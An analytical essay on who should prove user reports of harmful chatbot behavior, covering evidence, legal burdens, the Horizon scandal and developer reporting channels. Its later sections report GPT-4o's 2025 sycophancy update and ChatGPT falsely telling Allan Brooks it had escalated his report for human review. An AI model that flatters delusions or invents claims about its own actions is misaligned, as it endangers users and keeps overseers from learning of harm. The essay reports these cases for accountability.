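# Who bears the burden of proof when users report harmful model behavior

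## What a report of harmful model behavior is and who holds the evidence

A behavior report is a statement by a user, or someone else affected, that an AI model's output or action was harmful or dangerous. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text, and people typically use it through a chatbot. Reports go to the developer, the company that trained the model and usually also runs the product. Some also reach regulators, public databases or courts. Whoever receives a report has to decide how much proof to ask for, and from whom, before acting on it. This is hard because the reporter and the developer hold different evidence.

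In an invented case, a woman has talked with a chatbot for several weeks with its memory feature on, so details from earlier chats carry over into later ones. One evening she says that a medicine her doctor prescribed is making her tired, and the chatbot tells her to stop taking it. She stops, and some days later she falls ill. She sends the developer a screenshot of the answer and a short complaint.

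She is making four claims. The first is that the chatbot gave her this advice in this conversation. The second, which she may only imply, is that it can happen again, to her or to somebody else. The third is that the behavior is a defect, something the product should not do, rather than reasonable advice that turned out badly. The fourth is that it caused harm, which requires both that she stopped the medicine because of the answer and that she fell ill because she stopped.

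Each claim can be true while the next is false. The advice may have appeared as in the screenshot but never appear again because engineers have since fixed the fault that caused it. It may appear every time and still not be a defect, for example if she had written earlier in the conversation, outside the screenshot, that her doctor told her to stop taking the tablets if a certain rash developed, and that it had. It may be a defect but harm nobody, if she calls her pharmacist first and keeps taking the tablets. The illness can also be real even if the screenshot is forged.

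Research on real medical chats can find defective answers without establishing whether they harmed anyone. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) identified 15,555 health conversations in the donated chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A second AI model graded the answers, and roughly one conversation in five contained a high-risk one. The study did not trace what users did next, so the grades measure risk rather than harm. The grader then scored the same answers again with a profile of what each user had disclosed in earlier chats. About one in four conversations that had looked safe on their own now looked unsafe for that user. So a screenshot can hide a problem with an answer as easily as it can exaggerate one. However, the profile held what the chatbot could plausibly have known, which may be more than the product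 actually supplied to the model during the chat.

### Flaws, hazards and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, distinguishes flaws, hazards and incidents. A flaw, the broadest term, is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In the invented case, the chatbot's tendency to talk patients out of prescribed medicines is a flaw, and it is also a hazard as long as patients use the product. The woman's illness is an incident if the advice led to it.

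The boundaries of these terms are unsettled, as the version in which she rings her pharmacist shows. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as requiring actual harm, direct or indirect, so this case, in which harm was averted, is only a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents but note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. For Longpre and colleagues, the classification depends on whether the advice broke a policy. Whether a law requiring developers to report "incidents" covered this case would therefore depend on which definition it used.

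Calling something a flaw also assumes a standard for how the model should behave. If the developer has a written rule against telling users to stop taking prescribed medication, the woman can point to it. Without one, she and the developer are disagreeing about what a chatbot should say to a tired patient, which logs can't settle. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgments that others may dispute.

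Harmful model behavior calls for different handling than attacks or misuse. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from a May 2026 workshop of the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that results from misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction include hallucinations (invented facts), encouragement of delusions or self-harm, and sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. The medicine case fits among these malfunctions. If a stranger had hidden instructions in a web page that the chatbot read, and those instructions had produced the advice, the problem would be a security flaw. If the woman had asked for arguments to talk a relative out of a medicine he needed, it would be misuse.

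In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, from the same workshop, McGregor (2026) pointed out that misuse is also a security incident when a hosted model fails to refuse a request it is supposed to refuse.

Harmful behavior also differs from merely poor quality. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three product changes. Those reports could be right without anyone being in danger. But the same fault can cause both poor quality and danger. One of the three changes contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. This produces odd edits in a programming session, but a comparable loss of context in a health chat could remove the reason a patient must not skip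 a dose.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a common refinement that limits the draw to the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. Because of the random draw, two people who type the same question can get different answers, and a model may give a particular answer only once in several hundred attempts. A few reruns that don't reproduce a reported answer are therefore weak evidence that the model never gave it.

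Turning the randomness down does not fully remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely token, yet the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Modified software made all 1,000 responses identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model it took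 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard version, a slowdown that commercial services have had reason to avoid.

The text that the model works from is also much longer than the user's question. It normally begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user usually does not see. Small edits to it can matter a good deal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. A more ordinary edit at Anthropic, an instruction to keep answers short, passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

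The evidence also includes the conversation so far. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) had an AI model draft the user's side of 500 three-turn conversations, which they and physicians then reviewed. In each conversation, the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication. The researchers ran the conversations on eight other models, most of which newer releases have since overtaken. At the first turn, 26.4% of answers were unsafe, and at the second, 63.0%. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one, with a range of 24.4% to 96.2% across models. The tests used bare models without a system prompt, so the rates in finished products may well differ. Because answers depend on earlier turns, anyone who checks the woman's complaint by typing in only her last question is testing a different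 situation.

Memory extends that dependence to conversations she may have forgotten. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the feature can use. Users can open a summary of what it holds, but the summary may omit details. The sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it, and a shared link to the conversation doesn't show those sources. The stored material also changes, so a rerun from the same account a week later may start from different text.

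A user's stored beliefs or traits can wrongly sway a reply that should have been neutral and factual, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls "memory-induced sycophancy." As *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains, the user need not repeat the belief, because the memory system can supply it to the model again. The chatbot's own earlier replies can also affect later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared earlier chats in which the assistant had supported a user's misconception with chats in which it had pushed back. With one memory system, Zep, pushback lowered the later rate of sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on one test set and from 8.5% to 3.6% on another. If the woman wrote three weeks ago that she distrusted her tablets, and the chatbot sympathized, both messages may have influenced the advice without appearing in the screenshot.

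The remaining influences come from the product and the servers that run it. A developer can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Developers can also change default settings. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster, and most users kept the default. Requests also go to different servers. In August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to misconfigured servers, a share that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic says the routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others making similar requests saw nothing unusual, and both groups' reports were accurate.

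Even the developer can fail to reproduce what its users saw. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments initially kept Anthropic's engineers from seeing it. In 2025, engineers never reproduced the suspected effect of a different bug on one model, but they reversed the change there anyway as a precaution.

### Who holds which evidence

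Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator would need to explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser. The developer holds most of this information. The same is true in the medicine case, except for evidence of harm.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or exported transcript | User | The behavior occurred |
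| Diagnosis, doctor's instructions, circumstances she never typed | User | Whether the advice was a defect |
| What she did after reading the answer | User | Harm |
| Medical and pharmacy records | User and her doctors | Harm |
| Memory contents and settings | User in part, developer more fully | Recurrence, defect |
| Log, with system prompt, retrieved memories and tool calls | Developer | Occurrence, recurrence |
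| Model version, random seed, server and experiment, change history | Developer | Recurrence |
| Safety flags from automatic filters | Developer | Occurrence, defect |
| Similar cases from other users | Developer | Recurrence, defect |

Users can have stronger evidence than a screenshot. The participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's research used ChatGPT's built-in export, which gave them their complete histories and data on the model. Expert users can provide much more. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which showed that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's account did not verify every claim in her audit, though the symptoms matched closely. Few patients could produce a similar audit, so a standard of proof that required one would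 exclude most of the people who are harmed.

The developer may have less evidence than it appears to. Logs expire, access to them is disputed, and even a complete log would not contain the woman's blood tests. Anthropic also restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025, this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to find the bugs. A user's report can give the developer access to the log. The report is more useful if it identifies the model version and the product through which the user reached it. Developers need these details, but most reporting forms lack specific questions about them.

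Sometimes the reporter has never seen the chat. Wei and Heim include victims and other third parties among those who may report, and they argue for collecting reports from several groups because each may know something different about the same event. The person at risk may also not be the account holder. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 11% of health conversations from women in Nigeria and 9% of those from women in Pakistan concerned a dependent. If the woman in the invented case were too ill to write, her daughter might report that "some chatbot" told her mother to stop her tablets. The daughter could supply the hospital records and the date her mother stopped the medicine, but not the wording of the advice. Unless she knew which account her mother used, the developer might be unable to find the conversation.

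## What a burden of proof is and the arguments for placing it on each side

A burden of proof determines which side loses when there isn't enough evidence to settle a dispute. The daughter's complaint still needs an answer, even though she cannot quote the chatbot's advice and the developer cannot find the conversation.

### Two burdens and several standards

In law, "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a decision-maker to consider a claim. In most civil cases the plaintiff, the person bringing the claim, has to meet it first, with testimony, documents or objects, as Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* explains. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. A textbook summary, *§ 4.05 Key Points*, calls it the "risk of nonpersuasion" because the party that carries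 it loses if the decision-maker is not convinced.

These duties can fall on different parties. In some jurisdictions, a defendant who claims self-defense must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. A developer could handle complaints the same way. The woman in the medicine case would produce her screenshot and the date of the chat, and the developer would then have to show that the chatbot never gave the advice. Alternatively, the developer could hand over the log, and she would have to persuade a reviewer that it supports her complaint.

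Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, also discuss a tactical burden. It rests on whichever side would probably lose if the argument stopped then, so it can move many times in one dispute. The woman's screenshot places it on the developer. A log with different wording moves it back to her, and it moves again if she shows that the log comes from another chat. The burden of persuasion stays in place unless a rule moves it. Some presumptions do this by letting a court treat something as true until the other side proves otherwise, and the EU's Product Liability Directive contains several presumptions. So "the burden has shifted" may mean only that one side needs to respond to the latest evidence, or it may mean that this side will now lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

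A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before someone accepts it or acts on it. According to EBSCO's *Burden of proof*, civil cases commonly require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and criminal cases require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". The legal publisher Nolo attributes the difference to the stakes, because a criminal defendant may lose their liberty, while the loser of a property dispute faces a smaller loss. Drug regulators reason similarly when they set a low standard for reports of side effects, collecting them on suspicion alone. Responses to a complaint about a chatbot range from opening one log to taking a product away from millions of people, so there is no reason to expect one standard to suit them all.

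### How sure to be before acting

Each action that could be taken on a report has its own threshold of probability. Suppose an action causes a loss of C whether or not the report is true, and prevents a loss of L if the report is true. If the probability that the report is true is p, the action prevents an average loss of p × L. The action is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L.

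Suppose a review of the woman's log costs $200 and could avert a $100,000 loss. The threshold is 200/100,000, or 0.2%, so the review is worth its cost even if the developer expects 99 in 100 such complaints to be groundless. If withdrawing the product would cost $10 million and avert a $12 million loss, the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%. The same screenshot can therefore justify the review without coming close to justifying the withdrawal.

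The review figure is slightly generous because it assumes that reviewing a true report always leads to a fix. If only one in four such reviews does, the average loss averted falls to $25,000 and the threshold rises to 0.8%, which is still very low.

A withdrawal makes sense only if all four claims in the report are true: the behavior occurred, can recur, is a defect and causes harm. So p should be the probability that all four are true together. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of the first claim and 90% sure of each later one, assuming the ones before it are true. Then p is about 69% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below 83% even though each claim looks well supported on its own.

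The legal standards fit the same scheme. Acting on a false report wastes C, and ignoring a true one forgoes L − C. If the two mistakes are equally bad, C is half of L and the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we treat his maxim as a ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, although criminal courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.

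The rule doesn't account for the developer paying the full $200 when most of the $100,000 loss would fall on the user. If the developer expects to lose only $1,000, through compensation and lost customers, its private threshold is 200/1,000, or 20%, which is a hundred times the threshold based on everyone's losses. A developer that follows its own interest will therefore skip many worthwhile reviews, even if it acts in good faith.

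The rule also ignores fairness. It could justify suspending an innocent user's account on a 5% suspicion if the feared loss were large enough, and it gives less weight to people whose losses are small in money. It doesn't determine who estimates p, which matters when the estimator is the company the complaint is about. It also treats each report separately, but a team with time for only some of the worthwhile reviews has to rank them, roughly by p × L per hour of work.

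### The case for burdening the developer

Supporters of placing the burden on the developer argue that it holds the evidence, can prevent the harm, profits from the product and chose to release it. These reasons support different burdens.

One argument for placing the burden on the developer is that it holds most of the records, and a user can't produce records she has never seen. But to disprove harm, the developer would need the user's medical records and her own account of what she did. The natural solution is to divide the burden of production item by item, so that each side provides the evidence only it has. This doesn't settle who should be held responsible when a log is missing. Holding the developer responsible would give it a reason to keep every conversation indefinitely, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy, while holding the user responsible would let the developer benefit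 from deleting logs quickly. The least bad arrangement seems to be a fixed retention period, with the developer responsible for any logs missing from that period.

The premise about prevention is open to the objection that developers cannot always foresee harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on criminal liability and AI agents, accepts that negligence may be hard to prove because agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer may also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation, for example when a user jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The paper responds that developers who confidently predict AI's benefits should not find its harms impossible to predict. It would allow the jailbreak defense only against sophisticated attempts, so that developers could not use it to excuse weak safeguards.

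Reports also change what a developer can foresee. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when AI safety logs and risk assessments are available, the developer has a duty to act on them. It cites the precedent that tugboat operators had to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom. On this view, a developer might be surprised by the first complaint about stopping medicines, but it could hardly claim to be surprised by the hundredth. The weakness of this argument is that it gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, unless another rule requires them.

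Profit is the least convincing of the four arguments as a reason to believe anyone. A company's revenue doesn't show whether its chatbot told a woman to stop taking her tablets, and users benefit from the product too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that some developers go further and argue that the benefits far outweigh even large-scale risks. But profit is relevant to who should pay for an investigation, because a company can spread the cost of reviewing logs over millions of customers, while an injured user has to pay for her own alone.

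The remaining reason to place the burden on the developer is that it decided to release the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would base a strong rule on that decision. A developer that keeps its practices closed would be legally answerable for every reported effect of its model, and would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered how it trains and runs its models with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognized standard.

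The obvious objection is that a bare accusation would then create a burden nobody could discharge, since no developer can show that its model was not the "some chatbot" in the daughter's complaint. Defenders can answer that developers could avoid the burden by registering, and that the rule could apply only after the reporter had shown that a conversation with this product took place. That condition would remove much of the proposal but make the rest easier to defend.

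### The case for burdening the reporter

Some reports are fabricated, and many more are probably mistaken. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and an honest user may forget the earlier message that made an answer reasonable. A developer with the log can expose a forged screenshot in minutes, so the risk of forgery is a reason to check what the model said rather than to make the user prove it. The log can't establish harm, though, because it doesn't show whether the woman stopped her tablets or why she fell ill. False reports therefore justify asking for more evidence from someone who wants compensation than from someone who wants the developer to look into the answer.

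Staff time is also limited. At $200 a review, a million complaints would cost $200 million. The developer decides how many reviewers to hire, and critics can fairly say that it should not escape scrutiny by hiring too few. But even a large team has to choose which complaints to review first, and an hour spent on an untraceable complaint delays a traceable one about self-harm. The limit on staff time supports asking a user for the date, the product and a link to the conversation, which take a few minutes to supply, but not asking her to reproduce the behavior.

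Investigating a report can also intrude on other people's privacy, because a developer may have to search strangers' conversations about their health to find out whether other patients received the same advice. The woman's own chat raises less difficulty, since she can agree to let the developer read it. Software can count similar answers in other chats without showing them to an employee, but somebody has to read at least a sample to tell dangerous advice from an accurate repetition of what a doctor said. Privacy is a good reason to limit such searches, but it doesn't justify making the reporter prove that the problem recurs across users, because she can't search their conversations at all.

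The remaining premise is that nobody can prove a behavior never happens. If a developer reruns a conversation 3,000 times without seeing the reported answer, it can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A rate just below that could still produce nearly 1,000 bad answers across a million similar conversations.

A fair rule need not require the developer to prove that the model never gives the harmful answer. The developer can use the log to show that the answer did not appear in the reported conversation, and can address recurrence by trying to show that the rate is below a stated limit. If the log has expired, the developer can no longer check the conversation, and one side must lose for lack of evidence.

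An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) recounts a dispute over such reasoning. Gaskins held that it was badly damaging public argument. Allen replied in 1994 that it is legitimate in litigation, because courts must decide under uncertainty and have standards of proof for doing so. His defense applies less well to a developer handling complaints about its own model, because the developer, unlike a judge, benefits from rejecting a complaint as unproven.

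### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain has tried one of these allocations on a large scale. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed false shortfalls at local branches, and the subpostmasters who ran those branches faced charges of theft and false accounting based on its figures. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900.

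The rule on computer evidence had changed just as Horizon was arriving. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless it was shown that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate through improper use of the computer, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly.

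Under this presumption, a defendant need only show that the software may have malfunctioned, and the party relying on it must then prove that it worked. But subpostmasters needed evidence about Horizon to show this, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) observed that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute. Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

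The number of overturned convictions is still changing. According to official figures from December 2025, summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a 2024 Act of Parliament had quashed at least one conviction for each of 611 people. Officials had also assessed the cases of another 101 people whose convictions the courts had already quashed. Scotland has its own Act, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* lists 64 quashed convictions among 100 cases as of February 2026.

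How far the presumption caused all this is open to dispute. GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* could not cite any subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it. DIGIT reported that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said a different presumption would not have prevented them. This is a serious argument against simply restoring section 69, since a prosecutor willing to withhold records of faults might also have vouched for the system. It also strengthens the case for access to the records.

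Horizon therefore supports the premise that, for behavior reports, whoever holds the evidence should produce it. It also shows how unequal the two sides can be. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defense. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence, a problem much like the one facing the woman with the screenshot.

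The analogy is limited because the Post Office used a machine's output to convict people, whereas a user who reports harmful behavior is asking a company to examine its own machine. A wrongful conviction is far worse than an unnecessary log review. Horizon therefore strongly supports a duty to open the records, but offers much less support for a duty to believe every complaint.

The opposite argument is that a heavier burden would swamp the system. The government warned that a restored section 69 might now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. It proposed limiting reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, similarly distinguished the direct output of a computer process from a recording of human action. A chatbot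 log contains both, since it records the user's words and the model's generated reply.

Experience in other countries suggests that stricter rules are workable. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He added that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning. In the United States, a committee report published by U.S. Courts (2025) set out a proposed Rule 707, which would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert evidence.

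British reform has moved slowly. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and Lord Keen was still asking what had come of it in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in February to restore section 69, but withdrew it. On 10 March she offered a narrower one, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after talks in which the minister, Baroness Levitt, favored changing court rules over legislation, Parallel Parliament records. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. In March the presumption was still in force, and campaigners were waiting for details of the new rules.

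### Safety cases and later complaints

Some proposals would assign the burden of proof before anyone has a complaint. One way to do this is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that people can test. Under such a requirement, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous. If the developer offers no evidence, that counts against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for placing the burden on developers and adds that governments would need the expertise to check what companies submit.

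Even a sound safety case may have no bearing on the woman's complaint, because it may cover only much larger harms. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind safety case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. "Severe" there meant more than $1 billion in damage, far above what many business customers would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar threshold, defining systemic risk as a single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A chatbot could persuade one patient after another to stop taking their medicines without contradicting a safety case written to that threshold.

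Complaints can still matter to safety cases because they are one way for a developer to notice rising risk after release. The worked example on misuse assumes that the developer will notice this and respond in time, with one month as an arbitrary placeholder for the time needed. OpenAI's incident plan provides for using complaints this way, and Blockport lists user feedback among the plan's possible triggers, alongside automated monitoring and warnings from employees.

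A complaint can also test a safety case directly if the case makes claims about individual conversations. Suppose a developer had claimed before release that its chatbot never tells patients to stop a prescribed medicine without urging them to ask their doctor first. The woman could then cite a written standard, and a single log could prove the claim false, but she would still have to show that the advice made her ill.

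## How developers receive, sort and answer reports

The woman's screenshot can't prove anything to a developer until someone there reads it and opens the log. She could press the thumbs-down button, fill in a web form, write to customer support, or submit the answer to a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Different people handle reports from each route, and possibly nobody reads those sent with the button, so her choice of route can matter more than the strength of her evidence.

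### Buttons, forms, bounties and emails

Pressing thumbs-down takes one click and identifies the exact answer she objects to. Developers then treat the vote mostly as a number. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these votes. Before a general release, OpenAI tries an update on a small number of users and checks their total thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with other usage measures. For an update in April 2025, it also used the votes in training, where the model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Her vote might therefore nudge later models away from such advice without anyone at the company learning that a patient had stopped her tablets. At Anthropic, feedback can also give engineers access to the conversation.

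Web forms let a user explain what happened. For their FLARE-AI proposal, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, four of which take reports for large developers. Two of these four run on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that handle vulnerability reports and bounties for other organizations. The survey describes the forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
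|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Google, AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |

If her chatbot is ChatGPT, the Report Content form is the natural choice, since OpenAI designed it for general users as well as developers. But it covers fewer kinds of information than any other form in the survey, so it gives reviewers the least to work with. OpenAI also has no documented process for passing these reports to other organizations.

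A bounty program would probably turn away a patient who reports a harmful response with a screenshot. Google's program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content to other channels. Anthropic started a bounty for model safety in 2024, but only people it invites can take part. Bugcrowd sorts reports of security flaws in OpenAI's products and coordinates the response, but the patient would have no such intermediary.

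Customer support has the advantage of accepting any message, but this means a report of serious harm arrives among questions about passwords and refunds. Someone has to triage the messages by seriousness, credibility and urgency before a specialist sees any of them.

Even experienced researchers told Longpre and colleagues they were unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish, and who else would see their reports. The survey did not compare response times or check whether reporters learn the outcome. Individual disputes give more detail on both, though they overrepresent failures, since people rarely sue over a complaint that a company handled well.

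### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

A company's leaders can receive a warning and still give more weight to favorable metrics. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from many people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, count these emails among the first signs of trouble. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they alerted the company to the new behavior. The senders were delighted with the product, so they would have had nothing to report on a form that asked what harm they had suffered. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet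 searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The next month OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The test results looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on April 25.

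The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

High approval ratings can hide danger. Suppose an update raises the share of answers users like from 80% to 84% but makes the chatbot dangerous for one user in 1,000. Even if those users disliked every answer, approval would fall only to 83.9%, and the trial would still look like a clear success. But they may press thumbs-up, because an answer that confirms a delusion is pleasant to read. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a flattering model is safe.

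The votes may have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and that training on it had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy.

In legal terms, OpenAI had left the burden of persuasion with its testers, who could offer only an impression. It later called the decision wrong and committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when trials with users look good. A company that stopped for every uneasy tester might never release anything, and some of these testers were mainly worried about tone. But another week of testing is a small delay, so even a modest probability of serious trouble can justify it.

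### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, had far better evidence than a screenshot. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI in California, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He began to recover after Google's chatbot Gemini told him the chance that his discoveries were real was close to zero.

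Brooks then tried to report the conversation from within the chat. Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), which draws on more than a million words of the chats, describes what followed. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks doubted this, ChatGPT added that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked for the report's status, and ChatGPT said the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

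ChatGPT could not do any of this. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew its systems, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

An invented confirmation is worse than an unanswered email, because a person who believes a report has gone through has no reason to send another. Brooks was skeptical enough to try elsewhere. According to Adler, another distressed user, who later died, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Such attempts never enter a developer's count of reports, so a low count doesn't mean that few people tried to complain.

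Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects, offered the full transcripts, and warned that other users might not escape as he had. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received a personal reply with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. Support then told him that chatbots can hallucinate and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad answers, which can't record any of the details he had reported.

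According to Tech Justice Law Project, a support agent eventually acknowledged that the experience went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". This was close to an admission that the behavior was a defect, but a court may give a support agent's statement less weight than a finding by engineers who had examined the log.

Brooks's report mentioned energy shields, tractor beams and national security agencies, which made it easy to mistake for a message from a confused customer. But the confusion was the harm he was reporting. A triage rule that gives less weight to reporters who sound unwell would work against the people this kind of model behavior harms.

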